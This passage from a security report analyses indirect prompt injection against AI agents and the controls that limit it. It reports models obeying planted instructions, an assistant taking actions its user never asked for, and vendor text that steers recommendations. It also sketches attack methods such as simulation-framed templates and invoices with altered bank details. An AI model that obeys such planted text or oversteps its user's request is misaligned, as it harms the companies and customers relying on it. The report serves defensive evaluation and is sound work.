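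Every model obeyed planted instructions in some attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5 percent of about 19,600 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5 percent of about 12,000. The rates for Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were 1.0 and 1.3 percent. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition, but participants saw the models only under random names.

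Although only a small share of attempts succeeded, determined participants eventually got Opus 4.5 to follow planted instructions in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Agents obeyed planted instructions 4.8 percent of the time when using tools, 3.1 percent when using graphical interfaces and 2.5 percent when coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lower because they built those scenarios from records of real coding sessions, which resemble the material developers use in safety training. If they are right, tests in invented settings may overstate how often agents obey in real use.

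More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success rates was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks worked on Gemini nearly twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's capability.

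Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful texts against all the models. The 44 texts that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of the texts that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one. One participant's template, which presents the situation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But success was partly luck, since many texts failed when Gray Swan reran them on the same model.

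Two test conditions push the rates up. Participants could see far more than real attackers usually can, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge, and the organisers asked model providers to switch off the filters that some normally run.

Other conditions push the published rates down. Each attack had to work in a single turn, so attackers could not build up a false story over several messages. The rates are also averages over beginners and experts, with every rough draft counted as a failed attempt, so a skilled attacker's finished text could do much better. The rates are an upper bound for attackers with less information, but not for the best attackers.

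### Attackers who don't know the task

Insiders often know exactly what a colleague will ask an agent to do, while strangers rarely do. Hofer and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps an attacker, using 80 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal, spread evenly over AgentDojo's four settings: office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. A language model wrote the planted text and revised it after each attempt, using the target's response and a score from another model.

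On average, general-purpose texts did at least as well as texts tailored to a known task, but the differences were tiny. Success rates against GPT-5 were 4.7 percent for general-purpose texts and 4.5 percent for tailored ones. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, they were 45.2 and 44.6 percent.

Other results from the same study show larger gaps, and the better-informed attacker doesn't always do better. On GPT-5, the general-purpose texts worked at least once on 30 percent of the 80 combinations, compared with about 14 percent for the tailored texts. The tailored texts succeeded more reliably, but on fewer tasks. Hofer and colleagues ran four texts against each combination, six times each. If those 24 runs had been independent, each kind of text would have worked at least once on about two-thirds of the combinations, so repetition again helped less than the simple formula predicts.

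Lack of knowledge hindered the attacker more in an unfamiliar setting. Hofer and colleagues took general-purpose texts that the attacking model had practised on office, banking and chat tasks, and tried them on travel tasks. The texts worked almost as well as before against Qwen3-4B but never worked against GPT-5, though the GPT-5 result comes from only 20 combinations.

Attackers who didn't know the agent's task also depended more on having a strong model write the planted text. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the writer, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7 to 0.4 percent for general texts, but only from 4.5 to 2.8 percent for texts tailored to the task.

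A stranger who correctly guesses that a company uses an agent for invoices, and who has a strong model to write the text, may gain little from knowing which invoice the agent will read or what the user will ask. Insiders have a larger advantage when outsiders can't tell what kind of work the agent does. Both of Hofer and colleagues' attackers could also practise on the target model, but neither could practise on a company's own configuration, as an insider could.

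Insiders such as employees, suppliers and criminals who have broken into a supplier's email account also have genuine bills to copy, an advantage that this experiment did not measure. The texts that worked on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the job, such as a bill with plausible payment details. Blunt commands that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. GPT-5 also often stopped to ask the user for more details, which defeated attacks that depended on it acting alone.

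### A vendor's text and a simulated buyer

The attacks described so far asked for something clearly against the user's interests. A vendor usually wants the agent to recommend its product, which looks much more innocent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a vendor could get that recommendation and whether the buyer would then agree.

In one experiment, an assistant running on GPT-5 helps someone choose among three products. The vendor of one product can write only the text that accompanies it and knows nothing about the buyer. In that text, the vendor instructs the assistant to keep the product at the centre of the discussion, connect it to whatever the assistant knows about the buyer's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The assistant already has legitimate access to the buyer's notes or history, so the vendor gets a personalised sales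 pitch without seeing any private information.

Wang and colleagues ran 144 matched blocks under each condition, one for each combination of 24 kinds of task, two buyer profiles and three levels of product quality. Within a block, only the vendor's text changed. Six language models each played the buyer in three simulated environments, which differ in how the assistant obtains information and decides when to offer help. The table gives averages across the six models.

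| Environment | Buyer accepts, neutral text | Buyer accepts, vendor's instructions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE, where the assistant reads the buyer's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL, where the assistant first decides whether to step in | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim, where the assistant retrieves memories of the buyer | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Most of the effect came from the first two instructions. With GPT-5 also playing the buyer in PARE, acceptance was 11.8 percent with neutral text. Keeping the product central raised acceptance to 43.8 percent, and connecting the product to the buyer's needs raised it further, to 79.9 percent. Adding offers of help, which completed the set, brought it to 88.2 percent. Without the connection to the buyer's needs, offers of help lowered acceptance.

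In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues showed simulated buyers fixed proposals of different lengths and found that length did not explain the higher acceptance. Without the personal connection, more than doubling a proposal's length to 970 words raised acceptance only from 55.8 to 60.5 percent. Buyers accepted a 338-word proposal with the right connection 90.7 percent of the time, and they rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration.

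These gains don't show how many real purchases a vendor could win, because language models played all the buyers, and a finance director with a budget may be harder to persuade. The promoted product always met the buyer's basic requirements. In a third of the blocks it was also the strongest of the three products, so accepting it in those blocks did the buyer no harm. The vendor's text still led buyers to accept some of the weakest products, but less often.

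Part of the gain also came from buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. When GPT-5 played the buyer in PARE, it accepted one of the three products in 36 percent of blocks with neutral text and in 90 percent with the vendor's instructions. A real company would have to decide whether it needed to buy anything.

The contrast with Hofer and colleagues' results is still large. GPT-5 rarely obeyed planted instructions to make an unauthorised payment or delete a file, but in PARE it recommended the vendor's product in nearly every block, compared with 43 percent of blocks with neutral text. This is probably because recommending a product was already its job, so following the vendor's instructions didn't require it to do anything unusual. A low success rate for data theft is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a vendor's instructions.

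### Text that people had really planted

Researchers wrote or commissioned all the attacks above. Khodayari and colleagues instead took 100 different texts that people had planted on public websites and checked whether language models obeyed them. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, a total of 5,200 tests. The models followed the planted text in 81 tests, or 1.6 percent.

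Small open models obeyed planted instructions most often, in 4.2 percent of tests overall and 8.0 percent of those where they received the page as plain text. Commercial models whose developers keep the weights private obeyed in 0.6 percent of tests. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

Across all 13 models, agents obeyed the planted instructions in 3.9 percent of tests when they read a page as plain text, compared with 1.1 percent when they read its code. Format mattered because most of the planted text was invisible to human readers. A page's code usually contains signs of this, such as a tiny font size, and converting the page to plain text removes them. But part of the difference arose because the code was often too long for the model to process, and tests that ended in an error were counted as failed attacks.

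These tests complement the competition by showing how models respond to ordinary planted text. They don't show what a complete agent would do. A model that puts random numbers in a summary has obeyed the text, but it might still refuse to send out customer records. Many of the website owners wrote their text to annoy crawlers, and few had reason to refine it until it worked.

### Figures for current models

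Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from a card that OpenAI updated in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 percent of the time on two other versions of the model. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded on Sol only about 0.05 percent of the time. A company that looked only at the rate for direct attacks would badly underestimate the risk from the email its agents read.

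Anthropic's reported attack success rates for Claude Fable 5, released in June, are lower, though the tests differ. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers could adapt their text and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, a version of the same model with different safeguards, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

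The newest comparison across developers is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. It adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error |
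|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The order of models with similar rates means little. All the published percentages fit 210 runs per model, probably 42 scenarios run five times each, so Gemini 4 Carbon would have obeyed about five times and Claude Fable 5.2 about 21 times. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap widely. Large gaps are more informative. The gap between two versions of Grok suggests that a company can greatly change its exposure by switching models.

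PromptArmor sells security against such attacks and advertises the high success rates as a strength of its benchmark, so its rates are best read as results for attacks it selected to be effective. They are still relevant, since real attackers would also prefer effective attacks. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports even worse results from another company's test in August, in which every leading model tested failed in most of the 147 workplace scenarios.

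OpenAI reports a rate of 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while PromptArmor reports 33.3 percent. This ninefold difference is larger than the gap between most of the leading models on either test. The two companies used different tasks and attacks, and perhaps different settings, so both figures can be correct, but neither is a general rate for the model. A company choosing a model is better off comparing several models on the same test than comparing figures from different developers, and testing the models on its own tasks would be better still.

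### From success rates to successful attacks

A laboratory success rate of 10 percent is compatible with a web on which one page in 124,000 contains an injection, because the two figures have different denominators. The laboratory figure is the share of planted texts that an agent obeys once researchers have made sure that it reads them, while the web figure is the share of pages that contain planted text, whether or not any agent obeys it.

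A company would need both kinds of figure to estimate its risk:

successful attacks per year = items read per year × attempt rate × attack success rate

Suppose an agent reads a million tickets, emails and documents a year. The two success rates below are within the range that experiments have found, but the two attempt rates are invented.

| Items with a planted instruction | 0.5% of attacks succeed | 10% of attacks succeed |
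|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One success in 20 years | 1 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 a year | 100 a year |

The two rates in this calculation are not independent. Attackers who learn that an agent obeys easily are likely to try more often. Those who try for money will probably write better instructions than website owners who want to annoy a crawler, so a company can't multiply the success rate for pranks by the number of serious attempts.

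No experiment measures the attempt rate, because researchers choose how much text to plant. Gray Swan's participants made more than 270,000 attempts in three weeks because they had permission and could win prizes. That number doesn't show how many customers, suppliers or employees would do the same to a real company, where they could lose an account, a contract or a job. Better tests can help a company choose between the table's two columns, but only counts of planted instructions in real tickets, emails and documents can show which row it is in.

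## Tests of the controls

A planted instruction does harm only if its author can put it where the agent will read it, the model obeys it, the agent has authority that the author lacks, and the action goes through. Each control aims to prevent one of these conditions. Researchers have tested some controls by running hundreds of attacks with and without them. Others, such as phoning a supplier, come from fraud prevention and are based on experience with people.

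### Restricting and labelling what the agent reads

The simplest way to limit write access is to let the agent read only text from people the company knows. For email this takes the two checks described earlier, one of the sending server and one against a list of known suppliers. For the building firm and its steel supplier, they would work like this:

| Who writes the text | Server check | Supplier list |
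|---|---|---|
| Stranger who forges the supplier's address | Stops the message, if the supplier has set up the records | Lets it through |
| Stranger with a lookalike domain | Lets it through | Stops it |
| Criminal in the supplier's mailbox | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Employee who edits a shared file | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Together the checks stop both kinds of impostor. They don't stop a criminal who has hijacked a mailbox, because they verify the account and the criminal is using the real one. They also miss the employee's text, and a stranger's text once a colleague has saved it to a shared folder, because neither passes through the mail server.

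The drawback is small for an agent that pays invoices, since an employee can handle the first invoice from each new supplier. A support agent can't work this way, because it has to read text from anyone with a problem.

A company that can't keep outside text away from its agent can label that text. One labelling method, spotlighting, marks outside content so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions (*RATION*, 2026). *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, using seven hand-written styles of attack. For an agent running on GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of the most effective style from 45.1 to 0.3 percent, but the agent's completion rate for tasks with no attack present also fell, from 85 to 62.5 percent. With another model, GLM-4.7, the completion rate without an attack hardly fell, but under attack the agent finished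 only 48 percent of its tasks, compared with 89 percent without the labels.

A label also has to stay with the text. Otherwise, an agent that summarises a stranger's email in an internal note could turn untrusted text into trusted text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes that software outside the model mark every file the agent writes after reading untrusted content, and that the model be unable to remove the mark. This would not help against an employee who writes the instruction personally, because the label "internal" would be accurate.

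### Making the model less likely to obey

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. *MetaPI* (2026) describes one such model, Meta-SecAlign, which receives tool results through a separate input channel and is trained to distinguish that channel from its instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October test of agents that work through a computer's command line, the only one of three added defences that measurably improved security was trained into the model. A company that rents a commercial model gets whatever training the developer has given it, with no extra effort, but can't inspect or change it.

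Companies can also add defences around the model. The table gives more of Ying and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, again for the most effective style of attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 85.0% |
| Warning added to the prompt | 46.8% | 82.5% |
| User's request repeated after outside text | 17.6% | 90.0% |
| Small classifier that looks for injections (DeBERTa) | 3.6% | 40.0% |
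| Comparison of the agent's actions with and without the user's request (MELON) | 1.0% | 82.5% |
| Separate checking model (AgentVisor) | 0.7% | 85.0% |

All the figures for ordinary tasks are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests that there were only 40. A difference of 2.5 points would then be a single task, but the classifier's loss of 45 points would be 18 tasks and is clearly real. The classifier flagged a lot of harmless text as attacks.

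MELON stops the agent when it detects an injection, so the agent completed only 35 percent of its users' tasks while under attack, compared with 58 percent with no defence. A stranger who can't get an agent to leak anything could still stop it working by sending text that triggers MELON.

The warning in the prompt did nothing here, and prompt-level defences also did poorly in a newer test. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compared them with a system that restricts what the agent's software can do on the computer. On GPT-5.1, the restrictions stopped attacks more than 15 times as often. Since they can't have stopped more than 100 percent of attacks, the prompt-level defences must have stopped fewer than 7 percent.

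#### A checker that never reads the planted text

AgentVisor, Ying and colleagues' own system, uses a second model to check each action before the software carries it out:

1. The agent reads everything, including the planted text, and proposes an action such as sending an email.
2. The checking model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a short record of earlier steps and the proposed action. It does not receive the outside text.
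3. It judges whether the agent's role permits this tool, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user asked for.
4. If the action fails a check, the checking model explains why. The agent tries once more, and the software carries out the second version.

When Ying and colleagues removed the second try and only blocked bad actions, the agent finished 13 percent of its tasks under attack instead of 67 percent. Across their tests, they report an attack success rate of 0.65 percent and an average loss of 1.45 percent in completed work. The control lengthened an ordinary multi-step task from 6.5 to 9.1 seconds, and the company also pays for the second model.

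These results are probably better than a company would see against a skilled attacker. Ying and colleagues chose hand-written attacks because they consider them the most practical, so they didn't test text that a computer had optimised against the defence. They did test text that told the checker to ignore its security rules, which always failed, as expected, because the checker can't read it.

An attacker who understood AgentVisor's checks would ask for something that fits the task. Suppose a user tells the agent to pay the steel supplier's latest invoice, and a thief with access to the supplier's email has changed the account number on it. The user didn't name an account, so AgentVisor has nothing to compare the number with. A vendor's request to be recommended also fits the task when the user has asked for a product comparison. AgentVisor is therefore most useful against strangers and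 customers who want something outside the agent's normal job.

#### Filters and attackers who adapt

Filters generally become less effective once attackers adapt to them. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that defensive prompts and training offer no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows only how well a filter handles those attacks.

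Google keeps updating its defences. Gavish describes several layers in Google Workspace, the company's office software. Some are fixed rules that require the user's confirmation, remove suspicious web addresses or restrict which tools the agent can use one after another. Others are classifiers, instructions to language models, and training of the Gemini model. When Google's testers or outside researchers find a new attack, staff reproduce it and record it in a catalogue, and software generates variations for retraining the classifiers and Gemini. Staff can change the rules much faster than they can retrain a model, so they use the rules to block new attacks until retraining is finished.

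Google then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each improvement. This is the right comparison, but Gavish doesn't give the success rates, so customers can't tell how much any layer contributes. The process also starts from attacks already found, so it should work well against criminals who buy ready-made generators and less well against someone with a new method and one valuable target.

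### Reducing the agent's authority

A company can assume that its model will sometimes obey planted instructions, and can make sure the attacker gains little when it does. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's, a rule he credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

In the hotel example, the support agent would handle each ticket with the permissions of the hotel that filed it, so the database would not return other hotels' prices. An agent that read two hotels' tickets in one session should keep only the permissions both hotels have, so in practice it would start a new session for each ticket. But it could then no longer notice that ten hotels had reported the same fault.

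The rule also works against some insiders. When Alice's assistant reads Bob's email, it would lose access to any document that Bob can't open, so instructions hidden in the email could not extract those documents. The rule fails when the sender already has the necessary authority. If the company lets a supplier change its bank details by email, a thief in the supplier's mailbox can change them too.

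Applied strictly, the rule would make a mail assistant nearly useless, because anyone can email it and most senders have no permissions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a milder version. After the agent reads untrusted content, it can still summarise, classify and extract information, but software outside the model refuses high-risk actions or asks for approval. The model must not make this decision itself, because a hijacked model would grant access (*Delegation Without Trust*, 2026).

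Permissions can also limit more than which tools an agent may use. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which recipient or amount the agent may use, how much of the tool's result the model gets back, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. An accounts-payable agent might be allowed to schedule payments, but only to accounts already on file.

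#### Keeping untrusted text, private data and a way out apart

Willison's trifecta and Meta's rule of two suggest dividing the work so that no agent has every dangerous ability at once. One agent could read tickets without access to customer records, and another could look up records without reading free text from customers.

Closing most outbound channels is not enough if one remains. An agent with permission to send email, for example, can still leak data in a plausible message (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security non-profit OWASP, considers both rules helpful for limiting damage but not complete defences, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three properties (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Lists of permitted commands have made some attacks easier, because the commands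 the attacker needed were already on the list.

Vendors are the clearest exception to the protection gained by removing an agent's ability to open private data or send anything out. An agent needs neither ability to recommend a vendor's product, so removing them would leave the vendor's chances unchanged.

### Following information through a ticket

Information-flow tracking gives the company finer control. Software records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks those labels before every action. CaMeL, the best-known design for agents, combines this with two language models. One plans the work from the user's request alone. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* outlines the method, which would handle the hotel ticket roughly as follows:

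1. An employee asks the agent to answer the next ticket. Before anyone opens the ticket, the planning model writes a short program: fetch the ticket, extract the hotel's name and question, look up that hotel's record, draft an answer and send it to the author.
2. The reading model receives the ticket and returns a name and a question. The software labels both as coming from the customer.
3. The planted paragraph asks for every hotel's contact details and prices. The program contains no such step, and the reading model can't add one.
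4. Suppose the paragraph instead gets the reading model to return a rival hotel's name. The program now looks up the wrong record, and the software labels the result as readable only by staff and that rival.
5. Before sending, the software compares the recipient with the labels on everything in the answer. The customer may not see the rival's record, so the software blocks the email.

The protection in the fifth step depends on the company having labelled its records correctly. The model doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the paragraph wouldn't help an attacker.

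The fixed plan offers less protection against false content within a permitted step. The reading model could still write a misleading summary, and the labels would show only that it came from a customer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested a similar system, called FIDES, on AgentDojo. Planted text succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and zero times when FIDES enforced its policies. But the zero excludes harmless-looking messages that the policies allowed, as well as attacks that only altered the text of an answer, which is all a vendor would need to do to get a flattering comparison.

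The tests also leave out attacks that unfold slowly. Among the surveyed papers, Chu found no benchmark that measures attacks that span sessions, such as planting text in an agent's memory. Seven of the survey's 28 combinations of system component and timescale had no published defence.

### How much useful work the strict designs lose

Estimates of the controls' drawbacks differ widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared three systems on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. One, Progent, keeps the usual agent loop but checks every tool request against written rules.

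| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

An agent that completes 30 percent of its work is of little use to most companies. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of performance on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its performance comparable to an undefended agent's. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* agrees with *SecureClaw*, reporting that CaMeL stopped nearly as many attacks as the paper's own system but completed considerably less work. The critics each compared CaMeL with a system of their own, which gave them a reason to prefer results unfavorable to it, though not to fabricate them.

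Results for CaMeL disagree partly because researchers tested different things under that name. *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of the released code. *MetaPI* ran CaMeL with a default policy that allows every action, so only the separation between planning and reading protected the agent. *INFUSE* built a "CaMeL-style" control for its command-line agents and found that it barely changed how often attacks succeeded.

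Progent did worse in the same test. It reduced the work completed by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured, without a measurable gain in security. One likely reason is that a command line accepts free text that can do almost anything, which gives a rule much less to check than a tool with separate fields for recipient and amount. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations, but tool-based rules will probably transfer badly to a company's coding agents.

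Enforcing the policies also reduced the amount of work FIDES did, but much less than it did for a basic agent. With GPT-4o and the policies enforced, FIDES scored 8 percent higher than the basic agent on average and did better in every setting except travel.

The loss of usefulness should be smallest for repetitive work, because a company can write the plan for answering a routine ticket or matching an invoice in advance and use it thousands of times. The loss grows when the next step depends on the content of the text, as when a manager tells an assistant to "do whatever this email asks". That request also gives the email's author the most control, so some of the loss is unavoidable.

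### Limiting what one mistake can cost

Payment limits work even when an attacker has fooled the model. If a company lets its agent pay up to $2,000 per invoice and $10,000 a day without an employee's approval, the fake invoices of about $88,000 that criminals sent in October would all need approval. Without the daily limit, an attacker could split a large sum into many small payments. Staff have to spend time reviewing large invoices, and the limits do little to stop a customer who repeatedly obtains $50 refunds.

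For changes to bank details, companies can reuse the call-back check from their defences against business email compromise (BEC). The system holds the change until an employee confirms it by phoning the supplier. The employee must use a number already on file, since a criminal can put any number in an email. This is one of the few controls that work against a compromised partner, because a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox usually can't answer its phone. The thief could first ask the company to update the phone number, so changes to phone numbers need the same check.

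The FBI's complaint figures don't measure how many frauds such calls have prevented. The call takes a few minutes, and the event that prompts it is rare for any one supplier. It doesn't stop fraud by a vendor acting in its own name, who will confirm everything, or by an employee who can edit the stored phone numbers.

### Human approval and fatigue

Human approval seems to offer the same protection for every kind of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people judge which actions to approve. In August, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had asked for.

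Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the seven actions that should have been blocked. A second group used a model that approved routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participants. The model referred all seven, but participants blocked only 53.9 percent. The failures in this group therefore came from people approving flagged actions, not from the model missing them.

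A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40 percent. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant they had to decide later. The "never" rules worked every time they applied, but participants rarely chose them.

The assistant in Yan's study overstepped without any planted text, and no participant could lose real money. Some of the seven actions were arguably helpful, and 88 percent of the participants who were asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport. An accountant might be more careful with a customer list. But an attacker also tries to make an action look helpful, and a false invoice in a queue of genuine ones would look more ordinary than anything in the study.

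Eighteen decisions are also far fewer than many employees face. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust, so software that learns from them could wrongly treat them as a sign of trust.

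Fewer approval prompts should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval 84 percent less often in a sandbox. At that rate, an employee who used to see 200 prompts a day would see 32. This works only if the sandbox has the right settings. The remaining prompts should also show the information needed to decide, such as the recipient, the amount and the document that the bank details came from.

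### Logs and supplier contracts

An ordinary access log shows only permitted actions, so a company that wants to trace an injection must also keep the text that prompted each action. David C advises companies to consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool use. He adds that attackers usually have to refine their text, so a series of failed tool requests can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

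The agent must not be able to alter this record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' actions can now be stored this way, and that accountability also requires linking each agent to a responsible person or organisation. Full records take up a lot of space. They also contain the private data the company is trying to protect, so they need their own access limits.

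Logs make an attacker more likely to be identified, though they do not stop the first attack. That risk should deter employees, customers and vendors more than strangers and account thieves, who are harder to trace.

Contracts can bind vendors, whom most technical controls miss. A company could forbid suppliers to address its agents in price quotes, manuals or error messages except in ways they have documented, and reserve the right to terminate if they do. Under such a term, Alibaba Cloud's request for details of a customer's computer would have been a breach, whatever its purpose. A contract could also require suppliers to use two-factor authentication and report a hijacked mailbox within a day, and specify who bears the loss if they don't. These terms help only if the customer finds the planted text, and a small customer can rarely dictate terms to a cloud provider.

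### Official guidance

In advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C treats injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and prioritises fixed safeguards on the system's actions over attempts to keep malicious text out. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. David C illustrates the threat with a job candidate and "random external people" who send email.

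The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. One of them, the NSA (2026), announced it on 30 April and CISA followed a day later. Its recommendations cover all the conditions an attack needs:

- filters for planted instructions, which can "partially mitigate" the risk
- the minimum permissions for each task, with credentials that expire when the job is done
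- human approval of high-impact actions, with designers or operators deciding when it applies and never the agent
- logs of which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, which the agent can't write to.

The guidance rarely identifies the attacker. It mostly refers to "malicious actors", and its examples mainly involve outsiders who break into a component. In one, an intruder takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. Another involves an agent that handles customers' support tickets, but the attack comes through a compromised scheduling component rather than a ticket. Only one example involves a malicious insider, who gives the agent an order directly instead of planting it in a document.

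The agencies address vendors acting in their own interest only indirectly. They note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format without persuasive language. They do not discuss suppliers who plant such language in quotes or manuals.

The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends sandboxes for higher-risk agents, network connections that are closed unless needed, a separate identity for each agent and a way to halt any agent immediately. These controls limit the damage whether an agent goes wrong by itself or because of text that someone planted.

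Guidance that does not specify who the attacker is can still set good limits on the agent, but it is less help in choosing controls that depend on who is attacking. For example, the joint guidance does not mention phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details. It partly avoids this problem by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company whose agent changes bank details or searches every customer's records has gone beyond that advice.

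## Ranking the attack paths and the controls

A company choosing controls has to compare threats that have little in common, such as a support ticket that might leak customer records and a supplier's email that might redirect a payment. One way to compare them is to estimate what each would cost in an average year:

expected yearly loss = opportunities × attempt rate × chance of success × loss per success

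Opportunities are the number of tickets or emails an agent reads in a year or, for insiders, the number of employees. The chance of success is the chance that an attempt causes a loss, which requires the agent to obey and every later control to fail. It will often be lower than a laboratory attack success rate, because researchers usually count an attack as successful as soon as the agent acts.

Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* traces this kind of calculation to 1979, when the US National Bureau of Standards proposed annual loss expectancy for large data-processing centres. This measure is the cost of each harmful outcome multiplied by its yearly frequency, summed over all outcomes. The formula above splits frequency into three factors because each needs a different kind of evidence.

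| Factor | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | The company's own counts of tickets, emails and staff | Almost none |
| Attempt rate | Web scans, case reports, insider statistics | Nobody has measured it for tickets, supplier email or employees |
| Chance of success | Experiments with planted text | Results depend heavily on the model, the attacks and the controls |
| Loss per success | Fraud complaints and breach costs | Nearly all the cases involve deceived people or stolen passwords |

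The attempt rate is mostly a guess. Khodayari and colleagues report a count per web page and Verizon reports a share of breaches, and neither figure can be converted into attempts per ticket or per employee.

Evidence on losses is better but still thin. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring companies against agents' failures, uses 31 public events to check whether its assumed losses are realistic. It warns that none of the events is an insurance claim involving an AI agent and that they can't be used to estimate frequency. It tentatively concludes that the largest losses come from automated financial decisions, while a coding agent's failure plausibly costs a company tens of thousands of dollars. It also tentatively concludes that losses from agents that handle documents or browse the web often start smaller but add up across many users.

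### An invented company

The table describes a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees whose agents answer customer tickets, process supplier email and search internal documents. Every input is an assumption. Even the $123,000, the average loss per business email compromise (BEC) complaint to the FBI, is an assumption when applied to agents, because it comes from frauds against people.

| Path | Assumed opportunities per year | Assumed attempt rate | Assumed chance of success | Assumed loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
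|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tickets | 200,000 tickets | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| Supplier email | 40,000 emails | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | $123,000 | $12,300 |
| Insiders | 5,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | $300,000 | $45,000 |

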